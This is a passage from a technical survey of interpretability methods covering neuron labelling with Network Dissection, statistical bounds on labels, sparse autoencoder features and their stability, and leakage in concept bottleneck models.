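where κ is a measure of closeness, such as exp(−d²) for two points at distance d. At the tiger corner, the positives contribute about (1 + 0.0003)/2 = 0.50 and the negatives about 0.02, so the density is 0.48. At the lion corner it is −0.48. The concept activation region is roughly where the density is positive, although in practice a support vector classifier finds a similar boundary from fewer examples. The TCAR score is the share of a class's inputs that fall in the region.

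On handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, the TCAR score correlated at 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 with the share of each class that people had marked as having the concept. The TCAV score correlated at 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. The comparison favours TCAR because TCAR measures how often the concept is present, which is what people recorded, whereas TCAV measures how the output responds to the concept. A network could detect black wings on every crow without using them to classify the bird.

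A more flexible classifier is also more likely to compute the category itself instead of reading it from the activations, which is the problem that control tasks address. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer and found that classifiers could read the standard tumour grades from its activations with 90 to 100 percent accuracy. They conclude that the network had implicitly identified the grades, but the classifiers may have done much of the computation themselves, because doctors compute the grade from two Gleason scores and the network received both as inputs. Training the same kind of classifier on the raw inputs would show how much the network had added.

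### Labels for single neurons

Neuron labelling starts with a neuron and looks for its category. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a set of images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of image locations. The locations above the threshold form a mask, which they compare with the region that people marked for each concept:

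IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose that, over the whole dataset, a neuron's mask covers 1,000 pixels, the truck regions cover 1,500, and 500 pixels belong to both. The union has 2,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.25. The neuron receives the label with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since an overlap of 97 pixels would be enough in this example. Bau and colleagues found that using other thresholds changed the number of labelled neurons but not the ranking of networks.

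Human raters also judged the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, they accepted 71 percent of the method's labels for neurons that people found interpretable, compared with 91 percent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 percent of the method's labels, partly because its list of concepts had too few colours and textures, compared with 82 percent of those written by people.

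Bau and colleagues then rotated the layer's activation space at random. The rotation destroyed no information, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a neuron fell by 80 percent. Neurons therefore align with human concepts much more often than random directions do. This is compatible with the earlier evidence that a single concept can be spread over dozens of neurons. The result also means that failing to find a "truck" neuron is poor evidence that the category is missing, since a linear probe would work equally well before and after the rotation.

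### Error bounds and tests for neuron labels

Network Dissection does not show whether a different set of images would have produced a different label. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) addresses this by treating neuron labelling as the inverse of learning. A learning algorithm searches for a function that matches a fixed category, while a labelling algorithm searches for a category that matches a fixed function. Statistical results about learning therefore also apply to labelling, whether of neurons, directions or sparse autoencoder features.

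Suppose similarity means accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron is active exactly when the concept is present. With n independently sampled images and |C| candidate concepts, the following holds for every concept at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≤ √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) )

For 1,197 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.023, so the chosen concept is at most 0.046 worse than the best one on the list. For IoU, n includes only images on which the neuron is active or the concept is present. With 500 such images, the bound grows to 0.10. That is large next to Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04, though the comparison is rough because Network Dissection counts pixels instead of whole images.

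Accuracy has the tightest bound, which guarantees a good estimate of the score, but it can be a poor measure of similarity and so may be the wrong score to maximise. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, a concept appears in one image in 1,000 and a neuron is active on 5 percent of images. The two agree on 95 percent of images because the concept is usually absent and the neuron is usually inactive, but only 1.8 percent of the images that activate the neuron contain the concept.

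To measure stability, Yan and colleagues draw 100 new datasets from the original one, sampling images with replacement, and run the labelling method on each. They then build a set of candidate labels by adding the most frequent ones until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. Network Dissection's most frequent label appeared in an average of 79.2 percent of runs on ResNet-50, 91.3 percent on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and 27.8 percent on the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt. For CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to words with a model trained on images and captions, the figures were 66.9, 51.2 and 53.7 percent on the same networks.

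Yan and colleagues also derive a minimum probability that the set contains the right concept, but they assume that this concept is on the list and beats every other by a fixed margin. Räz worried that the network's category might not be on the list. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent trials, but they all reuse the same images, so a bias in those images would affect every run.

New images can expose such a bias. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) generate them from the proposed label. They select neurons with a clear preference, meaning that the 99th percentile of activation is more than ten times the median. For each neuron, they take the 20 images that activate it most, crop them to the active area, and group similar crops. An image-text model proposes two concepts for each group, and an image generator draws pictures of each concept. The activation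 rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99 percent of real images do. For one neuron, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, so they rejected the second concept.

On ResNet-50, the method's labels had an average activation rate of 86.29 percent, against 57.91 percent for CLIP-Dissect with the same word list. But the verification step discards every label below the initial average and then recomputes the average, which is bound to raise it. Without that step, the method scored 72.87 percent, so roughly half of its advantage comes from better proposals and half from dropping the worst ones. On a network trained on satellite photographs, which look quite different from the generated pictures, the full method still scored 75.45 percent, against 43.16 percent for CLIP-Dissect.

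The test improves on matching labels to the images that suggested them, but it shows only that pictures of curly coats activate the neuron. The neuron might respond just as strongly to anything curly. Checking this would require generating images of curly wigs and shaggy carpets as well.

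## Discovering categories without labels using sparse autoencoders

Probes need labelled examples of a category, and neuron labelling needs a list of candidate categories, so neither can find a category that nobody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder breaks a layer's activations down into a large set of features, known as a dictionary, without using labels. A person or a language model then names each feature by looking at what activates it. Researchers disagree about whether these features are the network's own categories or just one convenient way to divide up its activations.

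### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = z1d1 + ... + zmdm + c

Each row of the matrix E detects one feature, much as w does in a linear probe. The vector di has length 1 and is the direction that feature i contributes to the rebuilt activation. The terms b and c are constants. Dictionaries usually have many more features than the layer has neurons. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for a layer of 2,304 neurons in the language model Gemma 2 2B, with between 80 and 320 features active at a time.

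Training adjusts E, b, c and the directions to minimise the average of

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z1 + ... + zm)

over millions of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many features at once. Suppose an activation contains "truck" at strength 2 and "night" at strength 0.05, their directions are at right angles, and λ = 0.1. The loss is lowest when each strength falls by λ/2 = 0.05, which gives 1.95 for "truck" and 0 for "night". The penalty therefore removes weak features but also shrinks strong ones.

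Newer designs avoid the shrinkage by limiting the number of active features directly. TopK keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka nests small dictionaries inside larger ones.

### Naming features and scoring the names

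People cannot read through tens of thousands of features, so language models usually name them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source pipeline for this. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues use, one model reads up to 15 of the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". A second model receives the description and 100 test passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The description's score is the second model's accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending only about $50 on 540 features, including $45 on scoring.

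A poor name can still get a high score. Suppose the second model accepts 90 percent of the passages that activate a feature and rejects 90 percent of the others, for a score of 0.9. If only 1 in 100 ordinary passages activates the feature, the model will accept 9 of the 10 active passages and 99 of the 990 inactive ones in a sample of 1,000. Only about 8 percent of the passages it accepts as fitting the name would activate the feature.

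Testing on randomly chosen text can miss what a rarely active feature responds to. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but is active on only 0.01 percent of words. A random sample would probably contain neither, so a name that mentioned only Socrates would pass. They also object to averaging scores over all features equally, because this hides how the features that contribute most differ from the rest. In the dictionaries they tested, those features were harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. The ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8 percent of the total activation on an input.

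Two newer methods test a feature's name more strictly. *SAGE* (2025) proposes several explanations for each feature and repeatedly tests and refines them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) checks whether a language model given only the name can write text that activates the feature. Ji and colleagues did a similar check with generated images.

Even an accurate name for a feature describes only what activates it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed each feature in many contexts and found that few changed the model's output in a consistent direction.

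### Feature splitting and absorption

A category that has one feature in a small dictionary may have several in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, searched a dictionary of about 16,000 features for one that responds to words starting with L. They found two, one for lower-case "l" and one for upper-case "L". This kind of splitting does little harm, because an analyst who finds both features can combine them.

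Absorption is harder to notice. In another dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 means that a feature catches every case and raises no false alarms. But it did not activate on the word "short", which instead activated a feature specific to that word. The "short" feature's direction had only about a fifth of the main feature's alignment with "starts with S", but the feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. When the researchers removed the "short" feature, the model became much less able to give the word's first letter. Removing the feature had no significant effect if they first took the "starts with S" part out of its direction.

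The sparsity penalty explains this. If "starts with S" is (1, 0) and "short" is (0, 1), then the word "short" has activation (1, 1) because it has both properties. Two separate features would each have strength 1, for a total of 2. A single feature along (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds the same activation with a strength of 1.41, so the penalty is 29 percent lower. The "short" feature can include "starts with S" without making the reconstruction less accurate, because "short" always starts with S.

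Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one occurred only together with another, the broader feature stopped responding whenever the narrower one was present. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption is a serious problem for using features as detectors. For example, a "deception" feature could work well in general but miss one common kind of deception because that kind has its own feature.

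### Random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a dictionary that can rebuild activations from a few features has found the right ones. They used artificial activations whose true features they knew, drawing 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and building each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained dictionaries with matching settings: 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

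In the easier setting, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction in the BatchTopK dictionary. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. In the harder setting, which is closer to real text, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common.

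Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features. The TopK result makes it harder to generalize about sparse autoencoders. TopK differs from BatchTopK only in applying the limit to each input rather than to a batch, yet in the easier setting TopK succeeded almost completely while BatchTopK failed almost completely. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

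The artificial task may also be harder than the real one. Garg and colleagues estimate that storing M features with k active at a time takes about k log(M/k) neurons, ignoring constant factors. For the test's 3,200 features with 20 active, that is about 100 neurons, and the test provides only 100. If Gemma had 73,728 features with 160 active, the estimate would be about 980 neurons, and the layer has 2,304. However, the artificial features were independent, and correlations between real features should make them harder to separate.

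Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues instead tested whether trained dictionaries score better than dictionaries with random parts. In one version, they froze the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they froze the encoder's vectors. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they let the decoder's directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

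The soft-frozen dictionaries came very close to the trained ones on three tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on the accuracy of names, and 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, which measures how well a single feature predicts a labelled concept such as the language of a text. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, in which an experimenter copies feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now puts Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

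However, a soft-frozen dictionary can still learn the rough direction of a feature. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can therefore reach about 0.6 with almost any target, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The three scores barely distinguish a rough direction from an exact one.

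The fully frozen versions did worse on most tests. In one comparison, they explained about 60 percent of the variance, against 85 percent for the trained dictionary. They also scored around 0.6 on causal editing, and only about 30 percent of the features with frozen encoder vectors had names that scored above 0.7. The exception was sparse probing, where a dictionary with frozen decoder directions scored 0.70 in one setting, the same as the trained one. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

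### Different seeds, amounts of data and dictionary sizes

If dictionaries recover a network's own categories, then training twice on the same activations should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched features between the two dictionaries to maximize total similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The dictionaries shared 42 percent of their features on the small language model Pythia 160M, and 30 percent on Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features.

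Some unshared features had good names. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its name scored 0.865, although its partner in the other dictionary was almost unrelated. An analyst who trains only one dictionary could easily miss this feature. Even across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 percent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. The most frequently active features tended to appear in all nine.

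In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) present evidence that the instability is less serious than it seems. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75 percent, but most features reappeared in either nearly every dictionary or almost none. Removing stable features did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones.

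Their explanation is that different dictionaries describe the same region of activation space with different axes, just as two maps of a city can cover the same ground with grids set at different angles. The unstable features of one dictionary span nearly the same space as those of another, which supports this explanation. But that space has an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the whole, and two spaces that large would overlap considerably by chance. The explanation is plausible for circular categories such as the days of the week, which have no natural pair of axes.

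Sparse autoencoders also need much more data to learn stable features than to reconstruct well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Gemma dictionaries trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million words and word pieces. With 5 million, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2 percent of features strictly matched it, rising to 29 percent with 50 million.

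In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. To test completeness, they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether reconstruction improved. Many features improved it, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the 768-feature dictionary had nothing similar.

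One way to test whether an autoencoder's features are atomic is to train a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. In one experiment, this split an "Einstein" feature into parts including scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given the names of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. But the second autoencoder explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and the unexplained variance could include whatever is specific to Einstein.

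The sparsity penalty causes composite features, just as it causes absorption. If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, a small dictionary can learn six features and use two for a blue square. A larger one can learn all nine combinations and use one for the same square, which lowers the penalty. Leask and colleagues conclude that training larger dictionaries is unlikely to produce canonical units, and recommend choosing a size that suits the task.

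### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the view that networks have their own features and that dictionaries can find them. They strengthen the linear representation hypothesis by postulating that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features from a fixed list of M, with nonnegative strengths. They also require the feature directions to be different enough that the activation determines which features are present and how strongly.

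Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem also assumes that every set of K features occurs together in a wide enough range of strengths. In that case, no other dictionary of the same size can describe every activation exactly with at most K features, and no dictionary of any size can do it with fewer than K. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K features for some inputs. They call the unique features atoms.

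They explain the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" to save effort. To describe a tree in a forest, this person would need to say "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", which takes more words than "tree". If trees and sidewalks appear in enough different combinations, separate words for them are more efficient. But hierarchies such as "truck" and "vehicle" violate the theorem's assumption because some combinations never occur, such as a truck that isn't a vehicle.

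The recovery principle concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom, as real ones probably are. It says that such a dictionary, if it has the right sparsity and is close enough to optimal, still recovers the atoms that are most common in its training data. Let pi be the share of inputs in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms that rank below the m most common. A dictionary of size m recovers every atom for which

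pi ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. The proof assumes that no two atoms always occur together, but Peng and colleagues also prove a version for hierarchies. It guarantees features that are active in the right cases for both "vehicle" and "truck", although their directions may differ from the true ones.

The principle predicts that many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for tasks such as search. About 70 percent of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger ones.

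Dictionaries trained on different data should also share the atoms that are common in both. Across pairs of training sets, such as Wikipedia-based texts and texts from other sources, 26 to 59 percent of features matched. For comparison, Peng and colleagues also matched principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. At most 15 percent of these matched, with a median of 1 percent, so similarity between the training sets probably does not explain the feature matches.

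The most distinctive prediction is that broad features that split as dictionaries grow should eventually return. In a dictionary of size 512, a feature for words starting with "a" caught 96 percent of test cases starting with "ab". At size 2,048, the closest feature caught only 24 percent of them, and a separate "ab" feature had appeared. At size 131,072, a general "a" feature caught 95 percent, alongside separate features for "ab", "ap" and others. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest, which suggests that an overly strict sparsity limit causes much of the splitting.

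These results are encouraging, but the theory predicts them only loosely. If the frequency of the atom at rank r is proportional to 1/r², the principle guarantees a number of atoms proportional to √m. For m = 4,096 this is 64 times an unknown constant, whereas about 2,900 features persisted. Peng and colleagues also recovered far more atoms in simulations than the principle guarantees, so they think a stronger theorem may be possible.

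### How far the two bodies of evidence conflict

The two studies disagree more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Peng and colleagues treat a 26 to 59 percent overlap between training sets as evidence of stability, while Paulo and Belrose treat a 30 to 42 percent overlap between seeds as evidence of instability. Paulo and Belrose used a stricter matching rule that also required encoder vectors to match, but they kept the training data the same. In both studies, the overlap is far higher than chance would produce, though still far too low for the features to be a complete list of the network's categories.

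The recovery principle also fits several findings that seem to count against it. Paulo and Belrose found that common features are more likely to be shared and that larger dictionaries overlap less. If the number of recovered atoms grows like √m, where m is the dictionary size, their share of the dictionary falls like 1/√m, so a larger dictionary could recover more atoms and still look less stable. The principle also predicts the novel features that Leask and colleagues found in larger dictionaries.

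Researchers disagree about whether larger dictionaries will eventually separate composite features into atoms. Leask and colleagues tested GPT-2 dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 features, but the average number of active features ranged only from 35 to 44. Peng and colleagues raised the number of active features from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. A limit of about 40 active features favors composite features such as "blue square", so both groups could be right about the dictionaries they trained. Repeating Leask and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 with a looser limit would help settle the disagreement.

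The random baselines are also consistent with the evidence from recurrence. If two soft-frozen dictionaries start from different random directions and move as far as they can towards the same target, each reaches a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the target. Their similarity to each other is then only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the 0.7 needed for a match. In fully trained dictionaries, many features do match across seeds. Recurrence is therefore better evidence that a feature's direction comes from the activations than any of the scores that the soft-frozen dictionaries nearly equalled.

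The evidence also comes from different kinds of network. Most of the negative results concern activations inside language models, which have to carry whatever the later layers need to predict the next word. Peng and colleagues studied only the final output of embedding models and suggest testing internal activations next. This difference could affect the results. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tried to rebuild the vectors for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" from pairs of a word and its grammatical role. This simple structure explained more than 90 percent of the variance in every embedding model they tested, but for language models the lower bound was only 60 percent.

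A stable feature may not be atomic. In Zhang and McCoy's account, the network combines a vector for "chef" with a vector for "object of the sentence" by multiplication. A dictionary could reliably find a feature for "chef as object" even though the network builds it from two parts. Stable features could also come from the text itself. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which dictionaries trained on language models with random weights had features with plausible names, even though those models had learned no categories. A convincing test of recurrence should therefore include an untrained network as a control.

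### Evaluation against human concept annotations

Another way to judge a dictionary is to compare its features with human-labelled concepts. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used bird photographs labelled with attributes such as "striped belly", and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. For each concept, they searched for up to three features that together were active on the images with that label. Small groups matched the labels better than single features did, as one would expect if splitting is common.

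A feature can match "striped belly" because it responds to other attributes that birds with striped bellies tend to share. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to edit one attribute at a time, for example changing a solid belly to a striped one while keeping the rest of the bird the same. Their score is the average change in the features for the added attribute minus the average change in the features for the removed attribute. If the "striped" features switch on in 60 of 100 such edits and the "solid" features switch off in 50, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, out of a possible 2.

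Trained dictionaries clearly beat untrained ones on both tests, and the editing score for untrained dictionaries was close to zero. Three measures from earlier work did not reliably distinguish trained from untrained dictionaries. The results on the two tests address part of the criticism by Korznikov and colleagues, because they show that some evaluations can detect whether a dictionary has learned anything. But an untrained dictionary is a much easier baseline to beat than a soft-frozen one, which has a trained encoder and partly trained directions.

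Linear probes trained on the same activations matched the labels much better than any of the dictionaries did, so the activations contained information about the concepts that the dictionaries failed to isolate. An engineer who already has labels for "truck" should therefore probably train a probe, and use a dictionary to look for unlabelled categories.

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes. On bird images, TopK dictionaries matched the labels better as they grew to 2,048 features, but their editing score peaked early and then fell sharply, so some of the extra matches were probably coincidental. Peng and colleagues recovered labelled hierarchies of letter prefixes, cities and species best with 65,000 or 131,000 features. Part of the difference may again come from sparsity, since most of Klotz and colleagues' dictionaries could use only 32 features per image, whatever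 their size. Their JumpReLU dictionaries, which had no fixed limit, deteriorated less as they grew.

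## Training a network to reason through named concepts

Researchers use probes and dictionaries to find categories in a network after training. Engineers who already know which concepts a decision should depend on can build those concepts in from the start. A concept bottleneck model computes a score for each named concept and then computes its output from those scores. For example, a bird classifier might score a photograph for "black wings", "thick beak" and a hundred other attributes, then predict the species from those scores alone.

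### From input to concepts to output

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the model as f(g(x)). The encoder g turns an input x into concept scores, and the head f turns the scores into an output. Each training example needs concept labels c, such as "black wings: yes", as well as a final answer y, such as "crow". If L_C measures the error in the concept scores and L_Y the error in the output, there are three ways to train the model:

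- **Independent:** g minimises L_C(g(x), c) and f minimises L_Y(f(c), y), so the head learns from the true concept labels.
- **Sequential:** engineers train g in the same way and freeze it. The head then minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y), so it learns from the encoder's scores, including its mistakes.
- **Joint:** g and f together minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c), where λ sets how much concept errors count.

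Koh and colleagues tested these schemes on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes. The independent model misidentified 24.0 percent of birds, the sequential model 24.3 percent and the joint model 19.9 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for an ordinary network. On knee x-rays, with ten clinical signs of arthritis as concepts, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as the ordinary network. The bird models' concept scores were wrong about 3 percent of the time, against 9 percent for linear probes on the ordinary network. If concept labels are available before training, building the concepts in therefore seems better than looking for them later.

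### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose the head of a simple bird classifier computes two species scores:

crow = 2 × (black wings) + (thick beak)

thrush = 2 × (brown wings) + (spotted breast)

Given a photograph of a crow in warm evening light, the encoder gets the wing colour wrong. It gives 0.3 for black wings, 0.7 for brown wings, 0.6 for a thick beak and 0.2 for a spotted breast. The crow score is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the thrush score is 1.4 + 0.2 = 1.6, so the classifier outputs "thrush". A birdwatcher sees that the wings are black and sets "black wings" to 1 and "brown wings" to 0. The crow score becomes 2.6 and the thrush score 0.2, so the output changes to "crow". Koh and colleagues also replaced all the wing-colour values together, because a person who identifies the colour knows the correct value for each of them.

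On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. But the corrections came from the dataset's labels, and real users may make mistakes or not correct the concepts at all.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied 705 people who classified either emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or sparrows as one of two species. The model was right on eight of every ten items. On emails, people were right 76 percent of the time without help, 81 percent when they saw the model's answer, 83 percent when they also saw its concepts, and 83 percent when they could correct those concepts. The differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant. Seeing the concepts mattered more when the model was wrong. People who saw them were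 then right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the model's answer. Across both studies, the benefits appeared only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts, and actually used the corrections.

### Leakage

Concept labels are usually yes or no, but the scores are numbers, and the head can use their exact values. Suppose thrushes and wrens both have brown wings, and the encoder gives "brown wings" a score of 0.61 for every thrush and 0.64 for every wren. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept predictions are 100 percent accurate. But a head that computes 100 × (score − 0.625) gets −1.5 for thrushes and +1.5 for wrens, so it can use the "brown wings" score to tell them apart even though both have brown wings. This is called leakage, in which a concept score carries information beyond what its name implies.

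Leakage can make correct human input harmful. If a person confirms that a thrush's wings are brown by setting the score to 1, the head computes 37.5 and outputs "wren".

Joint training with a small λ encourages leakage, because the extra information improves the output and barely reduces concept accuracy. But leakage also occurs when the encoder learns without knowledge of the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", using handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. They then trained a head to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two scores. Both concepts were false for every digit, so the head should have been right 50 percent of the time, but it reached 69 percent. The encoder's confidence that a digit is not a 4 depends on what the digit looks like,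 so the score helps identify the digit.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head removes the difference between 0.61 and 0.64. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that rounded scores can still pass extra information to the head, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a lot about an image. However, a rounded score that always matches its label cannot carry more information than the label does.

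### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a concept's score reveals about the output than its true label does:

CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

Here ĉ is the score, c is the true label, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the output in bits. I is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If thrushes and wrens are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. Both have the true label "brown", so I(c; y) = 0, but the exact score identifies the species, so I(ĉ; y) = 1. The leakage is therefore 1, the maximum. A companion measure compares how much the concepts reveal about each other.

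Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on computer-generated shapes. Both predicted every concept correctly and were nearly identical on the other standard measures of accuracy. The researchers then replaced all the concept scores with the true labels. One model did as well as a head trained on true labels, but the other fell 67 percentage points short. The leakage measures had already distinguished the two models before this test. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

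A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts to make predictions. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored only 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck model, because it predicted the output from the image instead of from its concepts.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage comes from how engineers train these models. The concept loss trains each score to contain its concept, but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. They add a penalty that pulls each score towards one fixed value for "yes" and another for "no", which would push 0.61 and 0.64 together. In one test, the model had to identify an object's shape from named concepts that revealed little about it. A standard bottleneck model still reached 99.9 percent accuracy, but the strongest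 penalty reduced this to 24.9 percent. In a test on birds, accuracy fell only from 77.6 to 73.5 percent.

### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects that concept lists are almost always incomplete. If a list of animal attributes omits "scales", a model with a strict bottleneck may be unable to recognise reptiles. The paper proposes letting the model use information outside the named concepts while training it to respond properly to corrections. To do this, it adds a term to the training loss that measures the output error remaining after true labels replace all the concept scores.

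On a bird task with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 extra unlabelled neurons was right 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for a strict, independently trained bottleneck. Its concept scores were about as accurate as the strict model's, and it also did better when given corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species in its head were the same as in the strict model, compared with 4.5 for two strict models trained with different random seeds.

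These results show that leakage does not always make corrections fail. They are weaker evidence that the model is interpretable, because the extra 26 percentage points depend on unnamed information, and 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Where the model stores this information also matters. Parisini and colleagues describe a cancer model that encodes signs of metastasis in its "tumour grade" score, so a doctor who corrects the grade also changes that information. Storing the unnamed information in separate neurons avoids this problem, because the correction then overwrites only the named score.

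Concept embedding models give each concept a vector instead of one number, which leaves even more room for unnamed information. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "bottleneck" for models whose heads receive only numbers between 0 and 1. This definition excludes several of Koh and colleagues' own models, which pass on unbounded scores. It still allows leakage, because small differences between values, such as 0.61 and 0.64, can carry extra information.

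### Correct outputs from wrong concepts

A model can also reach the right answer through wrong concepts, and rounding the scores does not prevent this. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits and must decide whether their sum is odd. It could read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. An 8 and a 7 would become 0 and 1, whose sum is odd, as is the true sum, 15. The network would get every answer right while misreading eight of the ten digits.

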